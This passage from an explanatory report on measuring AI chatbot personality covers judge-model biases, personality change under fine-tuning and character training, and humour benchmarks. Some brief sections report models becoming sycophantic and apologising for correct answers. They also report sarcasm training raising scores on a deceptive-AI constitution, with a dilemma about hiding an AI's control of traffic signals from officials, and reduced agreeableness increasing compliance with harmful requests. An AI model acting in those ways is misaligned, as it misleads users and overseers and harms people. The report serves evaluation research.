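The figures are imprecise because they come from only 25 models. For responsiveness, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.86. People rated only 300 of the replies, which could have lowered the agreement. But the overall difference is large and supports judging models by what they write, except on deference, perhaps because it is hard to see in a single reply.

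### What sways a judge

Judge models and people can agree about a trait because both respond to something else, such as length. In the same study, verbosity meant padding such as disclaimers, so a long answer full of necessary detail shouldn't have been rated as verbose. But the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a model's replies, and people's at 0.44. The human ratings were much noisier, and correcting for that noise raises their correlation to about 0.79, which suggests that length influenced both groups.

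Warmth can have a similar influence. In what psychologists call a halo effect, one attractive quality raises ratings of unrelated ones. In *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a conversation with either an agreeable or a disagreeable chatbot. They rated the agreeable one as more conscientious (5.50 against 4.33), more emotionally stable (5.39 against 3.33) and more intelligent. The halo effect may not explain the whole gap, because the disagreeable chatbot's writing may really have seemed less calm. A judge model trained on human writing and human ratings could learn the same bias.

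Judges may also score different kinds of writers differently. When Mainz University psychologists had chatbots and people rate the same self-descriptions, the chatbots gave the human writers higher scores for openness and self-esteem than the human raters did. The human raters correctly identified 83% of the texts as human or AI, often from their length and stilted language, so their expectations about AI could have affected their personality ratings.

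Researchers can prevent self-preference more easily, by not letting judges rate models from their own family. This creates a smaller problem when some judges are stricter than others. If Claude is the strictest of three judges and doesn't rate Claude models, those models will get higher averages than equally good rivals. Researchers have to correct for each judge's severity before averaging.

A bias shared by all the judges and the models they rate is harder to find. Contreras found a possible case in responsiveness, where models' self-reports agreed much better with the judges' ratings than with people's. The judges and the rated models may have been trained towards similar standards for a good assistant. The difference in agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it was one of several comparisons, and the study was too small to rule out chance.

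### Several judges, human checks and style controls

Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks more than asking the same judge repeatedly does. When *Feedback Forensics* required Gemini's votes on a trait to be unanimous, average agreement with the human labels rose from 86% to 91%, at three times the cost, but agreement on the confidence trait fell from 80% to 61%. Judges from different companies are more independent, but they can still share a bias towards long or polite replies.

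Having people rate a sample of the same replies, known as human calibration, can expose such a bias. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used a judge model to score 48,540 simulated conversations for behaviour that might help or harm users. The majority view of human experts matched the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. Each criterion described an observable behaviour, which is probably easier to agree on than whether a reply is warm.

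A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank models unfairly. Suppose two models each write 1,000 replies, people consider 500 of each model's replies warm, and the judge disagrees with people on one reply in six. If its errors for model A are split evenly between calling warm replies cold and calling cold replies warm, A still gets about 500 warm replies. If model B's many emoji lead the judge to err only by calling cold replies warm, B gets about 667. The judge agrees with people on 83.3% of replies for both models, but B looks much warmer. Researchers therefore need to check the direction of the errors for each model.

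Style controls statistically adjust scores for features such as length and formatting. Chatbot Arena has introduced controls for formatting and sentiment, and Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks. In his study, the correlation between self-reported responsiveness and the judges' ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.67 after the adjustment, so those features don't explain why the judges and the self-reports agreed.

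Controlling for features such as length and emoji can also remove part of the trait being measured. Length shouldn't affect ratings of honesty, but writing a lot is part of being talkative. Emoji are a harder case because they may be one way a chatbot expresses warmth. A researcher could test this by adding emoji to some replies without changing the words, then having both model judges and people rate the two versions. If only the judges' warmth ratings rise, the judges are giving emoji too much weight. If people's ratings rise by the same amount, the emoji do make the chatbot seem warmer, and adjusting for them would make the score less accurate.

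## Do personality scores follow the trait when a model is retrained?

Fine-tuning lets a researcher test the same model before and after a known change. This is a cleaner comparison than one between chatbots from different companies, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what a gap between their personality scores reflects. When a developer trains a chatbot to be more agreeable, a valid agreeableness score should rise if and only if the chatbot's behaviour becomes more agreeable.

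This table shows four possible outcomes, using invented changes on a 5-point scale. The behaviour columns are ratings from people who don't know which version they are talking to.

| Outcome | Agreeableness score | Agreeable behaviour | Extraverted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and behaviour both move | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Only the score moves | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only behaviour moves | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |
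| Untargeted traits move too | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

If retraining changes a model's score but not its behaviour, the model may have learned to describe itself differently, or to agree with more statements of any kind. If only the behaviour changes, the test didn't detect it, as happened with OpenAI's tests when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025. Retraining can also change other traits, whatever happens to the intended one, and a developer who measures only the intended trait won't see those changes.

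### Before and after alignment tuning

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model examples of good replies to imitate. In preference tuning, they give it pairs of replies and train it to favour the better one. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured personality after each stage with its own test, TRAIT.

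TRAIT has 8,000 multiple-choice items, 1,000 for each of eight traits: the Big Five plus narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical and manipulative outlook). GPT-4 expanded 71 items from two human questionnaires into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then wrote five everyday situations for each one. In one item, somebody who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four answers are extraverted, such as keeping the walks social, and two are introverted, such as walking alone. A model's score is roughly the percentage of items on which it favours an answer that shows the trait, so random answers would score about 50.

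Two psychology professionals could tell which answers showed more of a trait in 97.5% of 200 sampled items. Models refused to answer only 3% of the Big Five items, compared with about half of those in the BFI. But swapping the order of the answers changed about a third of the models' choices.

Lee and colleagues compared the base model Llama 2 7B with two chatbots that other researchers had built from it in successive steps, first Tulu 2 SFT and then Tulu 2 DPO.

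| Trait | Change after supervised fine-tuning | Further change after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −1.4 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | +0.6 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | +0.2 |

Nearly all the change came from supervised fine-tuning, and some of it may reflect a new ability to take the test. When Lee and colleagues compared nine models, Llama 2 7B scored between 42 and 55 on five of the eight traits, close to the 50 that random answers would produce. Once a model starts to understand the questions, its scores will move away from 50 even if it behaves the same way with users.

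The researchers also looked for the traits in the training data, using a classifier that labels text as high or low in each trait. For seven of the eight traits, the score moved in the direction the supervised examples leaned. The preference data were almost evenly balanced, which could explain why the second stage changed so little. However, the classifier learned from TRAIT's own items, so it may share the test's quirks. The size of the lean also didn't predict the size of the change, since openness had by far the most lopsided data but its score moved the least.

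In TRAIT, a model chooses between prepared answers, so these results don't show whether the replies it writes itself changed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives indirect evidence that they might have. It used judge models to score sycophancy in the replies of several model families at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest increase, and preference tuning added little or nothing. The pattern matches the one for agreeableness, though sycophancy and agreeableness aren't the same trait.

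### Training compared with prompting

A developer can also give a model a personality by describing it in the prompt. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training works better. They trained a model to imitate people at the high or low end of each Big Five trait, using 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose trait scores were known. They then used this model to steer a second model as it wrote replies in 10,000 social situations. For each situation, the second model wrote a high and a low reply for each of the five traits, which made 100,000 short dialogues.

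The team then trained two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on the dialogues. The table shows the gap between the high-trait and low-trait versions' scores on two questionnaires, averaged over the five traits. The largest possible gap is 4.

| Questionnaire and model | Instruction in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, 8B | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
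| BFI, 70B | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| IPIP-NEO, 8B | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| IPIP-NEO, 70B | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting, but its lead over a plain instruction is at most 0.3 points, and the smaller model shows no lead on one questionnaire. Training had a much clearer advantage over a prompt containing ten example dialogues, which produced a gap of only 1.9 in the larger model on the BFI. The trained models' prompts still named the trait and the level to display, so the comparison doesn't show what personality the training would have produced without that reminder.

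Averaging hides differences between the questionnaires' results. After preference tuning, the high- and low-neuroticism versions of the smaller model scored 3.5 and 1.1 on the BFI, but 3.8 and 3.7 on the IPIP-NEO. The training therefore appears to have worked when measured with the BFI but not with the IPIP-NEO.

The team's reasoning tests show that models with nearly the same personality score can behave very differently. When prompted to be low in conscientiousness, the 70B model scored 1.6 for that trait on the BFI. After supervised fine-tuning for the same trait level, it scored 1.4. On maths problems, the prompted model averaged 32% and the fine-tuned one 62%, compared with 60% for the original model with no personality instructions. It is unclear whether an unconscientious character should make more mistakes or only sound careless, but in either case a developer could not tell from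 the questionnaire score which of these models to trust with arithmetic.

Fine-tuning had a smaller effect on reasoning, and that effect depended on the trait. The version trained to be conscientious averaged 60.9 across the reasoning tests, while the version trained to be unconscientious averaged 56.9. For agreeableness, the corresponding averages were 60.4 and 57.2. A team that changes a chatbot's personality should therefore check its abilities too, even if the training data contain only small talk.

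### Steadier answers, wrong profile

The dialogues in *BIG5-CHAT* exaggerate one trait at a time. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) used 2,467 personal essays, which are closer to ordinary writing. Each essay's label marks its author as high or low on each of the Big Five traits. They fine-tuned five models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-3.5, to write essays that matched a given profile, then had the models answer the IPIP-NEO.

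Training reduced the variance of the answers by about 15% to 33%, depending on the model and the answer format. In GPT-3.5, for example, the variance with numbered answers fell from 1.80 to 1.23. The format also affected the variance less after training. Across three formats, GPT-3.5's variance ranged from 1.52 to 1.81 before training and from 1.23 to 1.30 after training on essays.

Rajput and colleagues take the smaller spread as a sign of greater reliability, but it could also mean that the scores have become less sensitive to differences between personalities. They calculated the spread across 32 personality profiles, and a model should answer differently for each one. A model that answered 3 to every question would have no spread, even though its scores couldn't distinguish between the profiles.

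The models rarely matched a full personality profile, even though the prompts told them which traits to display. Two levels on each of five traits make 2⁵, or 32, possible profiles, so random guessing would match one on average. In the main comparison, no fine-tuned model matched more than two. The best result was three, from Gemma 7B before any training on essays. Guessing would match three or more about 8% of the time, and the team tested dozens of combinations of model and method, so chance could explain that result.

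Matching a whole profile is a demanding standard. If a model gets each trait right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

probability of matching all five traits = p⁵

If errors on the five traits are independent, a model with 60% accuracy per trait gets all five right for 8% of people, and one with 80% accuracy does so for 33%. The researchers blame the essays, because people weren't asked about anything that would reveal their personality when they wrote them. For example, a fine-tuned model labelled a conscientious student as unconscientious because the student had complained about dull calculus homework.

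Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, continued the pre-training of Llama 3 8B on text with no personality labels, so the model kept learning to predict text as in its original training. They made 11 versions, each trained on about 69 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from sources such as legal opinions, classic literature or programming forums. Every version then answered a 1,000-item Big Five test.

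All the scores were between 2.75 and 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest change from the original model was a drop of 0.42 in extraversion, in the two versions trained on programming material. With roughly 200 items per trait, that is probably more than noise. But extraversion fell in all 11 versions, whatever the training text, so the drops are weak evidence that legal or literary text creates a particular character.

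The study also traces personality to features of the text, but the published figures for the 11 versions don't support its suggestion that frequent commands make a model more extraverted. The correlation between the share of commands in the text and extraversion is −0.32, and the version with the most commands scored a middling 2.99. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with results on knowledge tests but didn't check whether the supposedly extraverted versions wrote in a more extraverted way. The model was also a base model, the type that failed Serapio-García and colleagues' reliability checks.

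### Traits as add-on weights

Training works better when the data clearly show the intended trait. In 2025, Maiya and colleagues released Open Character Training, a method for producing such data. It starts with a constitution, a list of first-person statements describing a character. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) describes the method's two stages.

In the first stage, a strong "teacher" model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The "student", the model that will acquire the character, answers the same prompts in its normal manner. Preference tuning then trains the student to favour the teacher's replies over its own. The method, called direct preference optimisation, increases this margin:

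margin = log(new probability of teacher's reply / old probability) − log(new probability of student's reply / old probability)

If the teacher's reply becomes four times as probable and the student's reply half as probable, the margin is log 4 − log 0.5, or about 2.1. In the second stage, the student writes reflections on its own character and holds conversations with itself, and the developer fine-tunes it on this text. The finished model behaves in character without being given the constitution.

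In *Persona Cartography* (2026), Baines and colleagues adapted this method to the Big Five. They had the teacher write both replies in each pair, so that the preferred one showed a trait and the other showed its opposite. For each trait they trained one adapter to raise it and one to lower it. An adapter is a small set of add-on weights that leaves the original model unchanged:

new weights = original weights + strength × (B × A)

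B and A are narrow tables of numbers whose product has the same dimensions as the original table. If the original has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B and A with a width of 64 together contain about 3% as many numbers. Setting the strength to 0 restores the original model, and a negative strength pushes the trait in the opposite direction.

The team checked the adapters with TRAIT and with a judge model it had calibrated against human-validated ratings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most thoroughly tested model, both measures showed that each of the ten adapters moved its intended trait in the intended direction, and by more than it moved any other trait. This is the clearest case of scores and behaviour changing together.

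However, the training helped produce that agreement, because its second stage has the model describe itself as, say, extraverted, and TRAIT partly measures how a model describes itself. A harder test would be to train a model only on extraverted replies and check whether its extraversion score on the questionnaire rises. *Big Five factor adapters*, an unpublished replication from September 2026, used only the first stage on a small Qwen model. According to a judge, all ten adapters moved their own trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than they moved any other trait.

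A companion page, *Personality in weight space*, explains why questionnaire results from that model need careful interpretation. Before any adapter was added, the model averaged 4.64 out of 5 on ordinary BFI items and 2.88 on reverse-worded ones, a strong tendency to agree. Training could change this tendency without changing the trait. The BFI measures openness with eight ordinary items and two reverse-worded ones, so if training raised every answer by 0.5, the openness score would rise by 0.5 × (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.3, even though the model had only become more likely to agree. Agreeableness, with five ordinary and four reverse-worded items, would rise by only about 0.06.

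Baines and colleagues also looked at behaviour outside the personality tests. Gemma 3 27B tends to write increasingly desperate replies when given a puzzle with no solution. The adapter that raised neuroticism made this worse, and the one that lowered it made the replies calmer. Lowering agreeableness in Llama made it comply with more harmful requests, possibly because the team's definition of agreeableness included concern for others as well as compliance. An agreeableness score alone wouldn't show which of the two had changed.

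The adapters didn't isolate the traits completely. When the researchers combined an adapter that lowered conscientiousness with one that raised extraversion, those two traits moved about as far as they had separately, but the effects on the other three were harder to predict. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) reports similar links between traits for steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes instead of retraining it. Steering one Big Five trait consistently changed others, even after the researchers mathematically removed the overlap between the steering directions.

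The researchers trained a control adapter designed to leave all five traits unchanged. It still made Llama apologise for correct answers after a user wrongly objected, almost as often as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Without the control, they could have attributed nearly all of the increase in apologies to agreeableness. A study that compares only the original model with the trained one can't separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the training method.

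Performance on general tests held up at moderate adapter strengths. When the researchers applied five adapters to Llama at once, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was likely to fall once their combined strength passed about 2. Larger models lost less performance.

### What else changes

Big Five adapters are a narrow test of side effects, because a developer may care more about honesty or sycophancy than about openness. *Side Effects of Character Training* tests a wider range of traits. It uses 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that Maiya and colleagues had already trained, each on a different constitution, such as humour, sarcasm, sycophancy or goodness, and scores every version against all 11.

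The scores came from *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models judge one another. A randomly chosen model reads two others' answers to a dilemma and decides which fits a constitution better. The judge doesn't know who wrote the answers, and the writers don't see the constitution. From many such choices, the method estimates how far each judge trusts each model, then gives more weight to judges that score well themselves:

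score of a model = sum, over judges, of (judge's own score × judge's trust in the model)

The scores add up to 1, and a formula converts them into Elo ratings. In an early trial with six models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to be loving and another prompted to be loving came top for that trait, while the original Llama came last.

Character training mostly had the intended effect. The retrained versions, each judged on its own constitution, scored an average of 156 Elo points above the original model, which corresponds to about 2.5 times the original's share of the judges' trust. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy and 226 for humour, but only 15 for goodness, probably because Qwen's developers had already trained the model to be good.

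Every other kind of training made the model less good, including training it to be loving. A developer who trained this model for humour and checked only humour would have seen a large gain and missed this loss. Part of the loss may come from the test, because all 200 scenarios were moral dilemmas, such as whether to share disaster victims' private data, and a joke that would be fine elsewhere could look callous there.

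Most surprisingly, sarcasm training raised the model's score on a constitution describing a harmful, deceptive AI by 140 points, compared with 115 points from training on that constitution directly. Sarcasm training may have changed the model's values, or the judges may have mistaken contempt for malice. In a dilemma about whether to hide an AI's growing control of traffic signals from city officials, the sarcastic model mocked the plan as "delightfully Orwellian", which a human reader could take as a refusal to deceive anyone.

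There is evidence for both explanations. A model that was only prompted to be sarcastic didn't get a high score for misalignment, and the judges described its replies as a performance, so they weren't fooled by every sarcastic reply. But the scoring method is weakest here, because it gives the most weight to the judges that seem most misaligned. *Context Awareness* reports a different test, in which researchers fine-tuned character-trained models on data known to cause broad misbehaviour. Sarcasm training protected Qwen 2.5 7B against this but made Llama 3.1 8B far more vulnerable. A side effect found in one model may therefore be absent or reversed in another, even with the same constitution.

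### A score from one context

The behaviour discussed so far was measured only in situations the researchers chose. Character training may change a model's manner in those situations but not in others. If so, a score that is accurate for the tested situations can be misleading about the rest.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to be warmer, using conversations about grief and loneliness, and then tests it on similar conversations. Its warmth score rises by 1.5 points out of 5. If such conversations make up 5% of the chatbot's use and its warmth is unchanged in the rest, the average rise across all use is 0.075 points. The developer could truthfully report a large improvement on the test, even though most users would never notice a difference.

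In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. The benefits carried over much better to other situations when the training used documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, stories about AIs that behave well, or practice at advising people on ethical dilemmas. The company's impression is that explaining why an action is right often works better than demonstrating it. Training does not always have such narrow effects, but a developer can detect them only by testing the model in situations that differ from the training data.

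*FATE-5* (2026) measures trained personalities in conversation as well as by questionnaire, but it chooses each conversation's topic to bring out the trait. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can show a trait, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model will. TRAIT presents five situations for each description, which gives some idea of how much a model's answers vary. Models split their answers three to two, in either direction, for 52% of the agreeableness descriptions but only 19% of the conscientiousness ones. A score from a few situations is therefore more reliable for conscientiousness than for agreeableness.

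A developer's instructions in the prompt are part of the context too. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested three kinds of training with three kinds of prompt and compared how much each affected the scores. The prompt accounted for 5% of the variation in scores for being loving and 57% of the variation in scores for misalignment. A misalignment score measured without instructions could therefore change a great deal once a developer adds them.

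The length of a conversation can also matter. Baines and colleagues used a prompt to lower Llama's openness and tracked it over 15 turns. Openness fell at first, then drifted back to its usual level, while an adapter kept it low throughout. A researcher who scored only the opening replies would have concluded that the prompt worked.

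## Do humour scores measure how funny a model is?

Humour training raised Qwen's Elo score by 226 points for its answers to moral dilemmas, but the scoring didn't require anyone to find those answers funny. Other humour tests do use jokes, but many of them test whether a model can recognise, explain or rank jokes written by people. A model could do well at these tasks and still write bad jokes.

### Four abilities called humour

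Recognising a joke means telling it apart from text that isn't a joke, or matching it to the situation it belongs to. Explaining a joke means saying what makes it funny. Predicting what people find funny means choosing the joke an audience will prefer, and producing humour means writing something that makes an audience laugh.

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) tested the first three abilities with cartoon captions. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) and *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested only explanation. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested production and prediction by having models both write jokes and rate them. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranked models by the jokes they produce.

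A model can be good at one humour task and bad at another. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, found that ChatGPT explained real jokes accurately but also invented explanations for invalid ones, so it could explain jokes without reliably recognising them. Of the three models Sakabe and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the funniest answers but was the worst at predicting people's ratings, while Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at predicting them but wrote the least funny answers.

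### New Yorker cartoons

Every week, *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Editors choose three finalists from thousands of entries. For many contests, the public has also rated the entries as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny.

Hessel and colleagues turned 704 of these cartoons into three tasks. In the matching task, a model picks which of five finalist captions belongs to the cartoon. In the ranking task, it has to tell a successful caption from a less successful one for the same cartoon. In the explanation task, it explains why a caption is funny, and people compare its explanation with a researcher's.

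*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) still uses the ranking task. One sample question describes a man handing a woman a hot dog outside a pyramid. The model must choose between a remark that the grill marks could pass for hieroglyphs and "Of course it's kosher – who do you think built this place?"

The table gives some of Hessel and colleagues' results. GPT-4 read a description of each cartoon, while three people looked at the cartoon itself. The third column is for a smaller model that the researchers trained on the captions alone.

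| Task | Guessing | Captions only | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the caption to the cartoon | 20% | 19% | 85% | 94% |
| Pick the public's favourite | 50% | 59% | 73% | 84% |
| Pick the editors' finalist | 50% | 65% | 68% | 65% |

The model that saw only captions was as good as people at picking the editors' finalists. It couldn't know how the captions related to the cartoons, so it must have relied on the captions' wording. A high score for predicting editors' choices is therefore weak evidence that a model gets the joke. The matching task doesn't have this problem, since the captions-only model did no better than chance on it.

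On the explanation task, people preferred the researcher's explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of comparisons. Models have since become much better at explaining captions than at ranking them. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a humour expert judged that more than 85% of the explanations by OpenAI's o1-preview captured the joke. But when the full o1 model had to choose between one of a contest's ten best-rated captions and one ranked around 1,000th, it picked the better-rated caption only 69% of the time. GPT-4o did so 67% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was barely above chance at 52%.

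The models lacked knowledge of the audience. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, labelled by which one the public had rated higher, and its accuracy rose to 79%. Adding o1-preview's explanations raised this to 82%. Five experts, including cartoonists and the contest's founder, averaged 78%. On closer pairs, with captions ranked in the 30s and the low 300s, the experts averaged 62% and the fine-tuned model 63%.

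*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) also made the task harder, by placing one top-ten caption among ten others ranked around 1,000th. This cuts the score for guessing from 50% to about 9%, but the test still measures how well a model predicts the same audience's taste.

Narad and colleagues' test, HumorBench, avoids judgements of taste by grading only whether a model's explanation of a cartoon caption includes the facts needed to understand it. One cartoon shows a politician addressing woodland animals, with the caption "As a weasel, I need your vote." A full explanation must mention that "weasel" is an insult for politicians and that the word has two meanings here. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 included 87.5% of the required facts, though no model exceeded 60% on the hardest jokes. The automatic grader was somewhat lenient, accepting 15% of the answers that human experts rejected and rejecting 7%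 of those they accepted.

HumorBench has a discriminant validity problem if its score is read as a measure of sense of humour. Models' ranks on it correlated at 0.74 with their ranks on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, was 0.94 after the researchers excluded models tuned for those puzzles. Models trained to reason about maths, science and code also scored higher than versions without that training. Narad and colleagues reasonably conclude that reasoning skills carry over to understanding jokes, but this means a developer could raise the score without making the model any funnier. Models' reasoning has improved a great deal since 2025, so current models would probably score higher on HumorBench than o3 did.

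### Puns and topical jokes

Cartoon captions are only one kind of joke. Loakman and colleagues collected 600 jokes in four equal groups. Two groups were puns, one on words with two meanings, such as "croaked", and the other on words that sound alike, such as "dyed" and "died". The other two were popular Reddit jokes, half of which relied on knowledge of particular people or events.

Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, explained every joke in about 100 words. One of the researchers rated all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and completeness, and counted an explanation as good if it scored at least 4 on both. GPT-4o did best, but no model reliably explained every kind of joke. The models omitted important details more often than they got things wrong.

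Puns on a word with two meanings were the easiest to explain. After controlling for model size, the odds of a good explanation were about 3.2 times as high for these puns as for topical jokes. Puns on similar sounds were harder, probably because language models learn from spelling and have only indirect knowledge of pronunciation. Topical jokes were only slightly harder than the other Reddit jokes, with odds about 6% lower. A test made up of simple puns would therefore overstate how well a model explains jokes in general.

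Some of the failures came from missing knowledge. One joke suggested that the maker of Tide Pods had paid for its Super Bowl advertisement with sales from the "Tide Pod Challenge", a craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat the laundry capsules. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B recognised the craze, but the smaller GPT-4o Mini thought the joke was that teenagers are messy eaters. A person who had missed the news story might fail this item too.

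### Writing and rating Oogiri

Oogiri is a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny reply to a prompt. Given "A taxi driver who has awakened", a player might have the driver offer to make a traffic jam "disappear". Sakabe and colleagues took 200 prompts, half of them pictures, from two Oogiri websites and assembled eight replies to each. Three were human replies, one with the most votes, one with an average number and one with the fewest. Three were jokes, one each by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The last two were a deliberately serious reply by GPT-4.1 and an irrelevant reply, taken from the most popular replies to other prompts.

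Four Japanese speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4 on six dimensions:

- novelty, or whether other people would have thought of it
- clarity, or how easy it is to understand
- relevance to the prompt
- intelligence
- empathy, which here means how relatable the reply is
- overall funniness

The same three models then rated every reply on the same scales. The table shows the average ratings for overall funniness.

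| Reply | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
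| Irrelevant | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People rated all three models as funnier than the least popular human replies but less funny than the average ones. The average reply is a fairer comparison than the most popular one, because each model had one attempt, while the most popular reply was the best of at least ten and sometimes more than a hundred. Apart from overall funniness, the models fell furthest behind the best human replies on empathy.

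The models' funniness ratings correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.22 for GPT-4.1, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.27 for Claude. Random differences between the four human raters will have lowered these correlations, but can't explain the ratings for irrelevant replies. People found these replies the least funny, while Gemini rated them 3.29, higher than it rated Claude's and GPT-4.1's jokes about the prompt.

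Training may have made models less likely to give low marks, as Sakabe and colleagues suggest, but that can't be the whole explanation, because all three models gave low marks to the serious replies. The irrelevant replies had been successful jokes elsewhere, so they still sounded like jokes. The models may have responded to that style without detecting that the jokes no longer made sense. GPT-4.1 gave these replies 2.62 out of 4 for relevance, while people gave them 0.94.

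Across the six dimensions, funniness correlated most strongly with empathy in people's ratings and with novelty in the models' ratings. The correlation with novelty fits the high marks for irrelevant replies, which are unexpected. The correlation with empathy doesn't prove that being relatable makes a joke funny, since people may rate a reply as more relatable because it made them laugh. But a developer who used one of these models to choose between jokes would probably end up with stranger jokes than people want.

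Although their ratings correlated only weakly with people's, all three judges put the three models in the same order as people did, with Gemini first and Claude last. Averaging over 200 prompts can reveal a small difference that single ratings don't show. But the same averages were badly wrong about how the models compared with people, as GPT-4.1 and Claude rated every model's jokes above even the most popular human replies. A judge model could therefore be adequate for ranking models against one another but useless for deciding whether they are as funny as people.

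### The HumorRank tournament

Ajayi and Mitra built HumorRank for the first of those purposes. They first had Llama 3.3 70B score jokes one at a time, but it gave them all nearly the same score. When they combined four marks into a score out of 100, 88.5% of the scores were exactly 70. They then had the judge compare pairs of jokes written for the same prompt, with ties allowed, and label features such as wordplay or a weak punchline.

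Ajayi and Mitra compared nine models on 300 news headlines and 400 more varied prompts, pairing every model with every other on each prompt, for 25,200 contests. They converted the results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as Elo for the probability of winning but fits all the contests at once, so their order doesn't matter. GPT-5 came first on both sets of prompts, winning 84% of its contests, and Qwen 2.5 7B came last with about 6%. HumorGen-7B, a small model that Ajayi and Mitra had trained for humour, came third on one set and fourth on the other.

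A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, produced almost the same ranking. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine models form 36 pairs. On the headlines, the judges ordered two pairs differently, so tau was (34 − 2) / 36, or 0.89. Tau was the same for the more varied prompts. The ranking is therefore reliable across these two judges, but both could share a preference that people don't have, as the Oogiri judges did for novelty.

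Ajayi and Mitra also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges but rejected them because each picked its own joke in 87.5% of its contests. This suggests that Gemini favoured its own jokes, since the Llama judge picked them only 63% of the time on the headlines. The evidence that GPT-5 did the same is much weaker, because the Llama judge also picked GPT-5's jokes 84% of the time. The trial of GPT-5 and Gemini as judges covered only five headlines.

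To check the main judges against people, the researchers had three master's students compare 90 pairs of jokes without knowing which models wrote them. Both jokes in each pair were real attempts at humour about the same headline, which makes choosing between them harder than telling a joke from a serious reply. The report gives the results as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters.

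### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement to expect by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Suppose two people each pick the funnier joke, A or B, in ten pairs and disagree on three, so the observed disagreement is 0.30. If their 20 picks include ten As and ten Bs, two picks drawn at random would differ with probability 10/19, or 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.30 / 0.53, or about 0.43, even though they agreed on 70% of the pairs.

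These are the alphas that Ajayi and Mitra report for the 90 pairs.

| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| All three people | 0.42 |
| Llama and one person | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.51 |

Llama appeared to agree with each person at least as well as the people agreed with one another. The researchers found no significant difference between human–human and human–Llama agreement (p = 0.81), but a test on 90 pairs could easily miss a difference.

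However, the alphas are hard to interpret because of how the researchers labelled the choices. They recorded the name of the winning model instead of A or B. If nine models win equally often, two choices drawn at random from the whole set will name different models about 89% of the time. But each pair involves only two models, so people who toss coins will disagree on only 50% of pairs. The standard formula would then give

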